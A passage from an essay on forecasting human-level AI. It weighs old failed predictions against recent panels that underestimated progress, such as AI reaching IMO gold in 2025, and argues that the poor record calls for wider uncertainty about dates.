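So the old failures are evidence for a longer wait, but not overwhelming evidence, and this calculation considers only how much time has passed. A woman who has waited an hour for a bus has good reason to doubt the timetable, but once she sees a bus at the end of the street, that hour is little help in estimating how much longer she will wait. AI researchers in 2026 can see language models that write programs and prove theorems, which did not exist in 1970. They disagree about whether these models are a sign that the forecasts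 are close to coming true.

Recent panels have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated, among other things, the chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84. The worst possible score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

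One striking example doesn't prove a general bias, since people tend to remember the forecasts that went most wrong. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* draws on broader evidence and concludes that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI progress in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. Epoch AI says an important disagreement between the two groups is whether better test scores will lead to large effects outside the tests, which a year of test scores cannot settle.

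The early optimists and the recent panels were also wrong about different things. Simon and Good expected machines to match people at everything, and were decades too early. The forecasters of 2022 underestimated how quickly AI would master specific problems whose answers people can check. A researcher could accept both lessons and still expect a long wait for a machine that can run a hospital. Neither record is much evidence about whether a hospital would let it do so, and adoption can lag behind working technology. The World Economic Forum's respondents in 2015 were far too optimistic about how soon driverless cars would fill American roads, even though engineers did get such cars to work.

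Armstrong and Sotala thought the poor record of past forecasts was a reason to be much less certain about any date, a more modest conclusion than many people who quote them draw. Greater uncertainty means giving more weight to both earlier and later dates. Someone who now expects human-level AI in 2042 should probably give more weight to the 2070s because of the failed forecasts since 1957. She should also give more weight to the next five years, both for that reason and because recent panels seem to have underestimated progress.
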